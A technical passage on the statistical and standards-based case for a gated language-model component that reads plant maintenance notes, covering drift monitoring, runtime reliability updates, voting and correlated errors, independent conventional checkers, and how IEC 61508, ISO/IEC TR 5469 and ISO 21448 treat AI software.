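A plant can detect some changes in its inputs quickly. If it receives 60 messages an hour and the share that are emergency notes rises from 1% to 10%, the expected number of notes rises from 0.6 to 6 an hour. An alarm that triggers at four or more notes in an hour would catch this change within the first hour 85% of the time. If the notes arrived independently, it would give a false alarm about once in 300 hours of normal operation. In practice, one breakdown can produce several notes, so false alarms would be more common.

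The plant can also monitor the share of outputs that the gate rejects and the share of words that never appeared in the calibration data. Neither measure needs labels, so the plant can track both continuously. If either moves outside its normal range, the plant can send every message to the supervisor until the team has recalibrated the gate, though one person may not be able to handle the extra referrals.

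None of these signals measures the failure rate. If the rate of dangerous errors rose tenfold, from one in six million messages to one in 600,000, but the messages looked the same, the site would go more than a year, on average, before the first error. Drift detection can show that the conditions behind a guarantee have changed, but the guarantee may no longer hold even when no drift is detected.

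### Updating failure estimates during use

Instead of relying on one calibration, a plant can keep updating its estimate from results in the field. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps separate records for each situation, such as fog at dawn or a clear day. The component can run in "shadow mode", where its outputs have no effect on the system while engineers record whether they were right. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

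(r + aW) ÷ (r + s + W)

Here a is the success rate assumed before any data, usually 0.5, and W is the weight of that assumption, usually 2. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If there is an 80% probability that a failure came from an emergency note, it adds 0.8 failures to the emergency record and 0.2 to the ordinary one. The method also combines the estimates for each situation into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

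Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector that finds people in road images. It found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a success rate of 65.3%. The overall rate doesn't show how poorly it did in fog at dawn or dusk, where it found 5 people and missed 17, giving an estimated success rate of 25%. Those 22 cases may be weaker evidence than they appear, because each person counts as a separate trial even though a detector is likely to miss several people in the same foggy image together. Assigning results to the wrong conditions is another risk. When Herd and colleagues moved results from clear days into the foggy record, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it did.

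The experiments did not include a language model, but the same records would suit the message reader. They would show which kinds of message need more testing or should always go to the supervisor. They would not reduce the testing needed to meet a strict limit. The usual settings amount to a uniform prior, so each kind of message needs about six million clean results to meet the allowance, and the allowance would then be met only by the expected value, not by a 95% limit. If emergency notes made up 10% of one site's traffic, collecting that many would take about 114 years.

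Estimates of this kind change slowly when new failures occur. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) starts with a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. One more miss would lower its estimated success rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The paper therefore uses subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + W), disbelief is s/(r + s + W) and uncertainty is W/(r + s + W).

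At run time, a monitor checks whether the detector misses too large a share of nearby cones. Belief in the safety claim increases gradually during periods without a violation, but a violation immediately moves belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues demonstrate this in a driving simulator and describe the rule as deliberately non-Bayesian, because they value a fast response more than an exact probability.

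The resulting number is better suited to deciding when to stop relying on the component than to a PFH calculation, because it no longer estimates how often the component fails. A message reader that fails at exactly its SIL 1 allowance has about an 8% chance of issuing a wrong permit in its first year. One confirmed error would therefore not disprove the SIL 1 claim, but it would be reason enough to send every message to the supervisor until engineers found the cause.

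## Adding voting and independent checks to the gate

In the running example, 0.006 dangerous errors an hour pass the gate because their scores resemble those of correct outputs. To bring that rate down to the SIL 1 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ an hour, a second check can miss at most one in 600 of these errors. Four checks that each miss 20% of them would together meet that limit if their misses were independent, since they would miss 0.2⁴, or one in 625.

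### What the second check has to catch

Without independence, the rule for two checks is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The last factor can be much higher than the second check's miss rate in an ordinary test. Suppose a second language model, like the first, wrongly permits 4% of the messages that give a reason to block. If both models tend to fail on the same messages, the second might miss 30% of the errors that pass the gate. That would leave 0.0018 dangerous errors an hour, which is 180 times the ceiling.

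Adding more checks does not solve this. Suppose 10% of the errors come from notes so misleading that all four checks miss them, and each check misses 11% of the rest. Each check still misses 20% overall, but together they miss 10%, instead of the 0.16% they would miss if their misses were independent. That leaves 0.0006 dangerous errors an hour.

The last factor is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the second check misses fewer than one in 600 of the errors that pass the gate, a team needs to test it on about 1,800 of them, and it must catch them all. Such errors occur once in 10,000 messages, so collecting 1,800 takes 18 million messages, as many as the failure-free test of the whole component requires. A test of 30,000 messages would contain about three such errors.

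### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of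 Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding makes that comparison wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to an unclear specification. They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

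Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The main shared fault was again geometrical. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This fault appeared in all three languages and across several agents.

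Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that groups averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. A vote easily removes an outlier like that, but not a fault that two of the three programs share. About 68% of the groups had no failures, but the worst had 419. A safety claim is about the one group that a plant installs, which might be one of the worst.

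### Why difficult inputs defeat independence

Eckhardt and Lee explained in a mathematical model why programs written separately can fail together. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program written for the task fails on x. For two programs developed separately in the same way, the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

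The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. In the next table, each program fails on 1% of inputs overall, but the difficulty is distributed differently.

| Where programs can fail | Chance of failure there | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any input | 1% | 0.01% | The same |
| On 10% of inputs | 10% | 0.1% | 10 times |
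| On 2% of inputs | 50% | 0.5% | 50 times |
| On 1% of inputs | 100% | 1% | 100 times |

Littlewood and Miller later allowed the two programs to come from different development methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

probability that both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If one method does well on the inputs that the other is more likely to fail on, the covariance is negative and the pair fails less often than independence would predict. But engineers rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it, as Littlewood and Rushby point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Low failure rates for the two separate channels therefore do not establish a failure rate for the pair.

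### Errors shared by language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models having the same developer or similar size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among models from different developers.

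These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, which is different from the miss rate of a second check. When the only answers are "permit" and "block", two wrong answers always match, so the relevant figure is how often both models are wrong on the same message. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by comparing forecasts of real events. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong.

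A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a vote of all 15 reached 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting cannot identify which one. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Giving reviewers different models also does not change the evidence they read. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three reviewers who approve an action by majority vote. When all three read the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time, and using different models reduced this only to 96.8%. When they had separate sources of evidence, the figure fell to 6.7%. The simulation's designers chose how faults spread, so the percentages do not predict what would happen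 at a plant. But if a technician forgets to write "not" in a repair note, every model that reads the note will probably misunderstand it.

### Voting over repeated samples

A cheaper form of voting runs one model several times on the same message and takes the most common answer. The agreement among these samples can serve as a confidence score, but here the votes decide the answer itself. If each sample is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority of an odd number n is wrong with probability

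Σ (j = (n + 1)/2 to n) C(n, j) × eʲ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ

| One sample wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.000001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting reduces the error rate when the correct answer is the more likely one and increases it when the wrong answer is. The value of e also varies from message to message. A model with an average error rate of 2% might be wrong 2% of the time on every message, or always wrong on one message in 50 and always right on the rest. Voting would nearly eliminate the errors in the first case and have no effect in the second. With only two possible answers, a large vote returns the answer with the higher probability under the model, which greedy decoding does in one run. When a confident error passes the gate, the model has given the wrong answer a high probability,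 so more samples would mostly repeat the error.

The same limit applies to votes among different models. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model of this with nine voters and an occasional shared failure. If each voter is wrong 2% of the time in normal cases, the majority is wrong in about four in ten million of them. But if one case in 1,000 is a shared failure, in which each voter has a 90% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 cases overall, and adding voters cannot lower that rate.

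A smoother version of the model, in which difficulty follows a bell curve, gives a similar result. A formula in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) implies that a majority vote among an unlimited number of models would still be wrong 0.18% of the time if each model were wrong 2% of the time and the correlation in the underlying curve were 0.5. If one in ten of those errors were dangerous, the message reader would make 0.011 dangerous errors an hour, about 1,100 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

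### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which made every move correctly. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the solution.

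For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one led all the others by k votes. If a correct answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of three. For the message reader, which has a 2% error rate, the formula gives one wrong decision in 118,000 with a lead of three and one in 5.8 million with a lead of four. If one error in ten is dangerous, a lead of four results in about 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors an hour, well within SIL 1. This assumes that every message has the same 2% chance of error.

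The puzzle came close to meeting that assumption. Every step was tiny, and each prompt contained the complete position, the previous move and a rule that determined the next move. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model got no step wrong both times. Answers had to match exactly, so nobody had to judge whether different wordings meant the same thing. Because the correct move was always known, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate before choosing k.

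They also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled again. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The discarded answers were rare, so removing them had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

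Even so, one step needed 18 votes. In sample answers for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The correct answer still won, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long task. Reading a repair note with an ambiguous abbreviation would be such a step, because the note may not contain the information needed to settle what the abbreviation means, and no rule in the prompt can supply it.

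If the steps counted as independent trials, a million correct steps would support an upper limit on the failure rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per step at 95% confidence. That is 17 times the message reader's allowance per message. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Where a task has rules this clear, an engineer can write a program to check each output instead of taking a vote.

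### Combining the confidence of several monitors

Another approach keeps the checks separate but combines their confidence into one number. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts with a system that engineers have proved safe under stated assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise. While the system runs, a monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. If the proof needs all the assumptions, the combined confidence can be the product of the estimates, so three estimates of 0.99 give 0.970.

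Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on how far the product, or a weighted average, can differ from the true probability, assuming that the monitored conditions are independent once certain information is known. In tests on a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones.

Dependence matters little when every assumption must hold. In the example, the chance that all three assumptions hold is at least 1 − 3 × 0.01, or 0.97, regardless of how they depend on each other. This is almost the same as the product of their probabilities. Dependence matters far more when one successful check is enough, as with safeguards added after a gate. Three checks that each catch 90% of errors together catch 99.9% if they are independent, but may catch only 90% if they are not.

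Small calibration errors are also unacceptable here because the checks must stop 599 of every 600 errors, a success rate of 99.83%. Ruchkin and colleagues define conservative calibration error as the largest amount by which a monitor's confidence exceeds the true probability. With an overestimate of 0.2 percentage points, the true miss rate could be more than twice the permitted one.

### A checker that may have no faults

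The second check can be a small program or circuit, rather than a language model, that keeps the machine stopped unless a sensor shows that the guard is shut. A limiter could similarly hold a motor below a safe speed whatever command arrives. Such a checker cannot read a repair note, but it may be simple enough for engineers to argue that it has no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby worked out what this argument is worth. Their starting point was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and its target was a PFD of 10⁻³. The second is hard-wired and much simpler. In their analysis, channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be fault-free. They prove that

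probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

If B is perfect, it always acts, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Knowing that B has a fault somewhere doesn't help predict whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because a failure of A suggests a difficult demand, on which B is also more likely to fail.

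The result has several conditions. Either channel must be able to reach the safe state alone, with almost no shared equipment. "Perfect" refers to the actual safety properties, so a proof that B meets a mistaken specification is not enough. An assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be independent, and they might not be. If A fails in testing because someone misunderstood the requirements, B may have the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels, which gives approximately

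C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are now the assessor's own probabilities. They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B plausible for a well-built system. The bound is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band for rare demands. Half of it comes from C, so further work on either channel could at best halve the result.

For a system in continuous use, with the simple channel acting as a monitor, the bound becomes an hourly rate:

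dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F_A × P_B

Here F_A is the hourly rate of dangerous failures in the complex channel, and M is the rate due to equipment that the two channels share. The next table applies this to the message reader, with M set to zero.

| Dangerous errors per hour reaching the checker | Highest acceptable P_B for the SIL 1 ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.12, without a gate | 1 in 12,000 |
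| 0.0155, the 95% limit after three errors in 30,000 messages | 1 in 1,550 |
| 0.006, with the gate as assumed | 1 in 600 |

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of P_B from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible, depending on how thoroughly engineers have verified the checker. The last two rows are within that range and the first is just outside it. The gate is useful here because it reduces the confidence engineers need in the checker, and a test of 30,000 messages can then support the claim about the model.

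P_B is a degree of belief, not a rate of one failure in 600 uses, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience in estimating it. The assessor believes that the checker either never fails or has a fault, which in the worst case would let through all 0.006 errors an hour for as long as the machine runs. As with any belief that a component has no faults, one failure in testing ends the claim, and the developer must then replace the whole checker. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement by allowing a "quasi-perfect" checker.

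### What the checker can observe

Even a flawless checker cannot protect against a hazard that its sensors cannot detect. The repair note in an earlier example read "guard back on, interlock still bridged". Bridging an interlock means wiring around the switch, so the circuit shows the guard as closed even when it is open. If a model misread the note, a checker that relies on this circuit would not catch the error. The checker needs a different signal, such as one from a second sensor on the guard.

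A program that searches the notes for words such as "bridged" or "bypassed" would not qualify as possibly perfect either. Engineers could prove that it finds every word on its list, but not that technicians will use only those words. It would also read the same text as the model and may fail on the same notes.

Two incidents that Littlewood and Rushby discuss show how the choice of signal can defeat a monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer used its data only if both main fuel computers had failed. One of them still counted as working even though it could not send its commands. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300, working as specified, treated a very fast roll as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics.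 The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their main displays while trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored signal and the real hazard is a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it can be good in one situation and poor in another. In the running example, suppose the checker's sensors cover 90% of the dangerous errors that pass the gate. The other 10% come from conditions recorded only in the notes, such as a crack a technician saw in a blade. Even with a perfect checker, 0.0006 dangerous errors an hour would remain, which is 60 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, the sensors would have to cover all but one in 600 of the dangerous errors that pass the gate.

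### Moving the claim to the checker

If the sensors cover every hazard in the analysis, the plant can base the whole numerical claim on the checker. The machine may then start only if the model permits it and the checker finds the required conditions. The model can block a start but cannot override the checker, which would still stop the machine whenever conditions were unsafe, even if the model wrongly permitted every message.

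Each wrong permit is then a demand on the checker. There are about 1,050 a year without the gate and about 53 with it, so the hourly limits apply in both cases. If the checker's sensors, logic and relay together have a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, the function's failure rate is below the SIL 1 ceiling whatever the model's error rate. Engineers can support that figure with component data and established development rules, as they would for any other safety circuit. The calculation does not rely on the model's accuracy, so the plant does not need to test the model on 18 million messages.

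The model and its gate are still useful because they can stop the machine for reasons that the sensors cannot detect, although the claim does not include this benefit. However, the machine will stop unnecessarily more often, because either part can now block it. In a system that has to keep running, a false alarm can itself be dangerous, as the A300 incident shows.

Some plants will need protection against conditions that appear only in the notes. They could require technicians to turn a lockout key whenever they find an unsafe condition, which gives the checker a signal it can read. The claim then depends partly on how often technicians forget to turn the key, so the hazard analysis has to include that rate. Without such a signal, any protection that relies on understanding the note depends on the language model, and the plant has to support its claim with evidence about the model's dangerous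 errors.

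## Presenting the claim under IEC 61508 and related standards

Under IEC 61508, an independent assessor decides whether a safety system meets the standard. For a language model component that reads messages, the assessor would spend most of the time on how the developers built the software, and might never ask how often it fails.

### What an assessor asks of software

Engineers add up failure rates for hardware, but for software they show that they used suitable techniques to avoid faults and control the effects of any that remain. The result is the software's systematic capability, an assurance level from SC 1 to SC 4 that expresses confidence in this work but does not specify a failure rate. Software with SC 2 is suitable for a SIL 2 function. The draft new edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) requires developers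 to apply techniques "graded against the required systematic capability".

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) turns each of the standard's software requirements into an item for the assessor to check. The assessor decides whether the item applies at the intended SIL, then looks for evidence that the developers met it. Developers may use a technique that the guidance doesn't mention if the assessor agrees that it is appropriate. The guidance also repeats the standard's informal scale of rigour.

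| Rigour | What it involves | Examples | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Limited objective pass criteria, or none | Tests based on judgement, field trials | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| R2 | Objective pass criteria that give high confidence | Tests that measure how much of the code they cover | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the software has the required property | Formal proof | SIL 4, where available |

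A conventional program can therefore become part of a SIL 1 function without anyone measuring its failure rate. In the draft of Part 1, which covers general requirements, IEC (2025) accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the numerical target as achieved. The rules for avoiding faults come from practical experience and judgement in industry.

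The assessor must also be independent of the developers. An independent person is enough at SIL 1. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, a new kind of technology would be a reason to choose the more independent option.

These checks still apply when a plant buys its model from a supplier, because the 61508 Association's guidance also covers third-party software. The next table applies some of the standard's development steps to the message reader.

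| Step | Gate and surrounding code | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | States exactly when the gate must block | States the aim, but cannot define the correct reading of every possible note |
| Detailed design | Sets out each step of the logic | Describes the network's structure, but not why it reads "bridged" as it does |
| Code | Reviewers can check every line | Reviewers cannot read meaning from billions of trained weights |
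| Module testing | Tests can run every branch | Tests sample a tiny share of possible notes |
| Modification | Engineers can trace what a change affects | New training can alter any answer |

The gate and its surrounding code could achieve a systematic capability in the ordinary way, but the model could not. Because a permit depends on both, the combination cannot have a systematic capability either.

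### How the SIL applies to the whole function

A supplier cannot properly sell a "SIL 2 language model". The draft of Part 1 says the standard can apply to part of a safety function but gives no final SIL for that part.

Ladkin and Littlewood explain that software inherits the SIL of any safety function it helps to carry out, and that the same SIL applies to any other software the developer cannot show to be separate. If the message reader shared a program with an assistant that drafts emails, and the team could not show that the two were separate, the email assistant would have to meet the same development requirements.

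The hourly calculation for the function includes only random hardware failures. If the server has three dangerous failures per million hours, and the network equipment and the relay have one each, the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, within the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵. The sum excludes the 0.006 dangerous errors an hour that pass the gate, because the standard deals with them through systematic capability. Adding them would bring the total to about 600 times the limit. An assessor should reject the function because the model has no systematic capability, but someone who saw only the hardware calculation would think the function met SIL 1.

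A certificate for the hardware could cause the same misunderstanding. According to the draft of Part 1, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs any AI software, including kinds for which the standard has no suitable development rules. Such a certificate would cover failures of the chip but not how often the model misreads a note.

A plant can also make a claim below SIL 1. The draft does not cover a single system that meets the tolerable risk by itself and needs less integrity than SIL 1. If demands are rare, such a system is allowed to fail on 10% of them or more. The message reader missed 4% of the messages that should have been blocked in its test, so it would meet such a target if the messages that should be blocked in use resembled those in the test. The plant would not be claiming a SIL, but it would still have to justify the figure in its hazard analysis.

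### What the 2010 edition says about artificial intelligence

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Part 3, which covers software, has an annex that guides the choice of techniques and rates each one at every SIL. The annex lists artificial intelligence as a technique for fault correction, meaning software that works out its own response when something goes wrong. It makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

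Although the technique is "not recommended", a developer may still use it after explaining why and getting the assessor's agreement. The entry doesn't describe a component that reads maintenance notes, so it neither forbids the message reader at SIL 2 nor permits it at SIL 1. An assessor could reasonably apply the same caution to the message reader, because in both cases no engineer wrote down in advance how the program would respond to a situation.

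The new edition removes the entry. In the draft of Part 7, which describes the techniques, the paragraph that used to explain the entry is now marked "Not Used".

### The statistical route for software with an operating history

The rule that software gets no failure rate has one exception. The 2010 edition offers three routes for existing software. A developer can show that the original development met the standard (Route 1S), that the software is proven in use (Route 2S), or that a later assessment makes up for gaps in the development records (Route 3S). Annex D of Part 7 supports Route 2S by applying the failure-free test formula to operating history instead of tests.

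The annex describes itself as "initial guidelines" and the approach as particularly suitable for operating systems, libraries and compilers. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2015) argued that this recommendation showed the annex needed revising. He cited the example, from his paper with Littlewood, of an operating system whose full sequence of inputs almost never repeats.

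One hundred similar sites would accumulate the 34 years of failure-free operation needed for SIL 1 in about four months, so the time required is no obstacle to a large company. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions are harder for a gated language model to meet.

The billions of questions a popular model may have answered elsewhere are not evidence for this claim, because they came from a different range of inputs, reached the model through other prompts and did not pass through this gate. The plant's own history also stops counting as evidence when the supplier updates the model.

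The record must also contain every failure, but many wrong permits will not lead to an accident. Four months without a reported incident could therefore include many dangerous errors. To find them, the team would have to compare the permits with later inspections at all 100 sites.

Each run must also start from a known state, which is harder to ensure than it seems. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because it uses the contents to generate random numbers. Each run therefore begins with data left over from the last one. A model server that stores parts of earlier prompts to save time could have a similar problem.

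The route is more realistic for functions with rare demands. If the gate stops 95% of the dangerous errors made by a model that misses 4% of demands, the component fails on 0.2% of demands, a PFD of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. To demonstrate SIL 2 at 95% confidence, the component must handle 299 demands without a failure, and it has a 55% chance of doing so. A company with several hundred plants might find 299 real cases in its archives, but it would have to check that the archived notes resemble the ones its technicians write today. The other parts of the function would also need a share of the permitted failure probability.

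Annex D is only informative, so an assessor doesn't have to accept such an argument. The draft of the new edition rewrites the annex for "in service software elements" and adds sections on when operating history is a valid guide to future use and examples of difficulties. IEC's (2026) summary of the final draft lists new wording, explanations and examples. A separate change brings the existing specification for reusing software, IEC TS 61508-3-1, into Part 3 and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4.

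### The third edition and its software technology classes

The third edition of IEC 61508 will be the first to state which kinds of AI software the standard covers. It sorts them into three "software technology classes" and refers readers to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The report bases its classes on whether engineers have suitable methods for developing and checking the technology. The two drafts that IEC circulated in 2025 treat the classes differently.

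| Class | Meaning in TR 5469 | Draft of Part 1 | Draft of Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it | In scope | In scope |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can fill the gaps | In scope if the developer also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In scope, with no condition |
| III | No known set of methods can fill the gaps | Only the hardware that runs it | In scope, with no condition |

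On its own, the draft of Part 3 would allow class III software without extra requirements. The scope text published for comment by BSI, the British standards body, adds a note that refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details but does not require them to follow either. The difference between the two parts may be a drafting error, since they also give different paragraph numbers for the same definitions.

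Other clauses in Part 3 suggest that the stricter version should apply. They require engineers to use Part 3 together with Part 1, and apply it to software in systems within the scope of Parts 1 and 2. Under that version, Class III software would remain outside the standard.

The public summaries of the final drafts (IEC, 2026) do not settle the question. According to the Part 1 summary, the scope clarifies artificial intelligence and otherwise refers to external guidance. The Part 3 summary lists ten technical changes and does not mention AI. A plant should therefore check the scope clauses in the published edition before relying on either draft.

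Voting on the final drafts closed on 13 November 2026. Two days later, the catalogue entries still listed the new edition as in development and gave no result. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so for now a new project has to use the 2010 edition.

Class II depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is also unfinished and sets requirements for the subject covered by TR 5469. According to DIN, the German standards body, its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. BSI says the specification applies to all types of AI and gives extra detail on machine learning. The third part contains worked examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but the text can still change. If IEC 61508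 appears first, class II software will for a time be in scope only under conditions not yet published in final form.

The draft of Part 3 also has a new annex on "data driven systems". It appears to deal with conventional programs that read their settings from data, not with machine learning, because its headings concern configurable parameters and the tools for setting them.

### Where a gated language model falls

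TR 5469 also defines usage levels, which describe what the AI does. The table gives an example of each for the message reader.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions | The model's permit releases the machine |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | The model marks doubtful notes and a supervisor decides |
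| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with the same division between automatic decisions and none | The model helps to write the code of a conventional checker |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A separate checker can stop the machine whatever the model permits |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | The model summarises old notes for a monthly report |

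With only a gate, the message reader is at level A1 because an accepted permit releases the machine without anyone checking the permit. The fallback to a supervisor does not change the level, because the supervisor sees only rejected outputs.

The class is more debatable. Existing standards cover the code that compares a score with a threshold, since it is ordinary programming. The model cannot be in class I, because nobody can specify, design and review its weights as the standard requires. For class II, the team would have to name methods that make up for this, such as freezing the model, restricting its answers to "permit" and "block", and setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee. These measures might be enough for a function with rare demands, where a few hundred well-chosen test cases can support the target.

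For the hourly SIL 1 claim, the message reader belongs in class III because no known confidence score separates its confident errors from correct outputs well enough, and a test of realistic size cannot show that such errors are rare enough. Under the draft of Part 1, the software would then be outside the standard, and documentation could not give it a SIL.

Adding an independent conventional checker moves the model from A1 to C. The assessor examines the checker under the ordinary rules for hardware and software, and the model can stay in class III because the safety claim does not depend on it. This arrangement is the second of the three that TS 22440 covers, in which a conventional safety function protects a system that uses AI. The plant's operator still has to show that the model cannot disable the checker, for example by changing its settings over a shared network.

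A model that writes the checker's code needs different evidence. IEC 61508 has requirements for development tools, and the third edition adds an annex on confidence in such tools. Engineers can review and test the finished code as they would code written by a person.

### Road vehicles

Three documents apply to car makers, compared with one for a process plant. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but treats software through development rules, so it has no permitted error rate for a neural network. It also mainly covers malfunctions, and a model can misread a road sign without malfunctioning. For example, the computer may work and the code may match the design, but training may have left the model unable to read that sign in low sun.

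ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which it calls functional insufficiencies. Under the standard, the manufacturer looks for scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour, reduces the known ones and shows by further testing that few unknown ones remain. A gate helps with inputs on which the model is known to be unsure. Errors made with high confidence mostly belong to the unknown scenarios, because the score does not flag them.

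The standard does not set one error rate for all cars. The manufacturer chooses and defends a limit on harm, then works backwards to a test target:

permitted rate of hazardous behaviour = permitted rate of harm ÷ share of hazardous events that cause harm

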